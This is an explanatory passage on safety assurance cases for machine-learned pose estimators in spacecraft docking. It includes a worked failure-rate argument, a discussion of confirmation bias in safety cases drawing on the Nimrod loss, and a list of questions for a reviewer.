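The fullest space example of AMLAS is a satellite system that detects wildfires and sends alerts. Hawkins and colleagues applied all six stages to it with the Scottish space company Craft Prospect. According to Paterson and colleagues, this work produced a complete argument for the learned component, built around the hazards of missing a real emergency and reporting a false one. The example shows that a team can fill in the templates for a space system, but Paterson and colleagues report no flight decision that relied on the result. It also does not address the hardest part of docking, because a fire alert does not steer the satellite towards another spacecraft.

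One case study in SAFEXPLAIN, a research project funded by the European Union, was a spacecraft that estimates a target's pose by camera and docks with it. The project developed a safety process for learned components, along with software designs and a demonstrator. It aimed to develop and demonstrate methods, so it provides no example of an authority approving a docking mission on this kind of evidence.

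ESA is working with KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space on a verification plan and software framework for machine learning in space. The three use cases are vision-based navigation, faults in satellite telemetry, and Earth observation. The partners hope to extend the handbook and prepare the way for an industry standard. Their project description contains no test results and no mention of a flight decision. Results from the navigation case would be especially useful if they included the failures and the reasons for each acceptance limit.

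### A worked argument about gross errors

An assurance case may claim, for example, that gross orientation errors are rare enough in the stated conditions. The sample requirement given earlier allows fewer than 1 orientation flip marked valid in 100,000 images between 10 m and 1 m. The team must justify that limit before testing the estimator against it.

At 0.05 m/s, this part of the approach lasts 180 seconds. If flips are independent and occur in 1 in 100,000 images, about 1 approach in 560 will include a flip at one image per second, and about 1 in 56 at ten images per second. These rates might be acceptable if the filter rejects each flip, but not if a flip leads to a collision. The team can test this in simulation by inserting flips that last one image, two images and so on, and recording when the servicer leaves its corridor. Synthetic evidence works well here because the test concerns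 the servicer's response to a known error.

The next step separates the network's errors from the performance of the onboard checks:

$$P(\text{flip and marked valid}) = P(\text{flip}) \times P(\text{marked valid} \mid \text{flip}).$$

Suppose the project starts with the best published laboratory result, 6 flips in 2,791 sunlamp images. The upper end of the 95% interval for that rate was 0.47%. If the true rate were that high, the checks could miss no more than 1 flip in 470 without exceeding the limit on silent flips. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 1,400 independent flips, all caught. The laboratory test produced six, and catching all of them would show only that the checks miss fewer than 39% of flips. Multiplying the two upper bounds gives a silent-flip rate of up to 0.18%, more than 180 times the limit.

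A renderer can supply enough images to test the limit directly. The team could also search for difficult rendered views until the network had produced 1,400 flips, then use those flips to test the checks. But neither test would show that flips in orbit have the same causes, or that the checks would detect them equally well. The table breaks the claim down further.

| Supporting claim | Datasets and checks | What synthetic evidence can show |
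|---|---|---|
| The limit on flips is strict enough | Closed-loop approaches with inserted flips | Most of the claim, if the model of the servicer's motion is accurate |
| The tests cover the stated conditions | Image counts for each combination of conditions | Full coverage of the list, but not that the list is complete |
| The network and checks meet the limit on rendered images | 300,000 independent test images | The whole claim |
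| Rendered images produce the same kinds of failure as real ones | Paired photographs, a second renderer, laboratory images, a trial in orbit | Sensitivity to the choice of renderer, but nothing about real materials or the real camera |
| The onboard checks detect flips in flight | Inserted flips, difficult rendered views, laboratory flips | That the logic works, but not how often it will work in orbit |
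| The estimator under test is the one that will fly | Matching file records and repeated tests on the flight computer | Nearly the whole claim, except for faults caused by the space environment |

The fourth and fifth claims are the weak ones, and more rendered images of the same kind wouldn't strengthen them. Laboratory images can show whether flips occur in the same views and under the same light as in the rendered images. If they do, the rate measured on synthetic images becomes more believable, though still unconfirmed.

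The project can instead change the design so that safety depends less on the unmeasured failure rate in orbit. For example, it could combine an operator's check at the 10 m hold point with the filter's rejection of sudden flips and a stopping distance based on an independent range measurement. The top claim would then be that a flip is unlikely to cause a collision. That claim would still need testing, but much more of the evidence would concern conventional software, whose behaviour engineers can inspect.

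### The objection from confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011) that safety cases encourage confirmation bias. A team that has to argue that its system is safe will tend to look for evidence that supports the argument and explain away the rest. In a hazard analysis, the team instead looks for ways the system could cause harm.

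The best-known example is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 people. The aircraft had a safety case, but having one had not made people look hard enough for the danger. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the safety case had missed serious fire hazards, and that a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway had undermined the work.

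A docking project can make the same mistake, for example by leaving out images with too much glare, reporting only the best of several networks or counting a rejected estimate as a success. Templates may make this worse, because a diagram with a document in every box looks complete even if some of the documents are weak. Paterson and colleagues themselves warn that reusing an argument inappropriately can be dangerous.

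Defenders of assurance cases reply that when a project relies on ordinary test reports, the people who want the system to fly select that evidence too. An explicit argument at least gives an outsider specific claims and assumptions to attack. AMLAS also requires verification to be independent of development. The reply is persuasive only if the outsider has the access and authority to challenge the argument. A second team should be able to see every failed test, commission new tests and stop the flight. For each important claim, it should write down what would make the claim false and then look for it.

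There is still little evidence that assurance cases written this way prevent more failures than other forms of review. Paterson and colleagues are evaluating AMLAS through further case studies, and they cite independent work by Borg and colleagues on a pedestrian emergency-braking system. Such studies can show that a method is usable and finds gaps, but showing that it reduces accidents would require comparing many projects, and there have not yet been enough docking missions to do that.

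### Questions for a reviewer

- Which hazards can a wrong pose cause, and what criticality category does the estimator have with and without its safety cage?
- Which parts of the mission plan fall outside the operating conditions, and what protects the servicer there?
- Do the scores come from the exact weights, target detector and computer that will fly?
- Who held the test labels, and how many times did the developers see a score before they chose the final network?
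- How many independent approaches support each failure rate, as opposed to individual frames?
- Which images did the team exclude, and what would the failure rate be if the estimator had failed on all of them?
- What measurements connect the renderer to the real camera and the target's real materials?
- Which wrong estimates can pass every onboard check?
- Does any check use a distance or orientation that came from the estimator it is supposed to check?
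- What errors did the team predict before the laboratory and orbital tests, and how close were the predictions?
- Which changes to the weights, the camera or the target would invalidate the case, and who has to approve the new version?
- What result would have persuaded the team not to fly?
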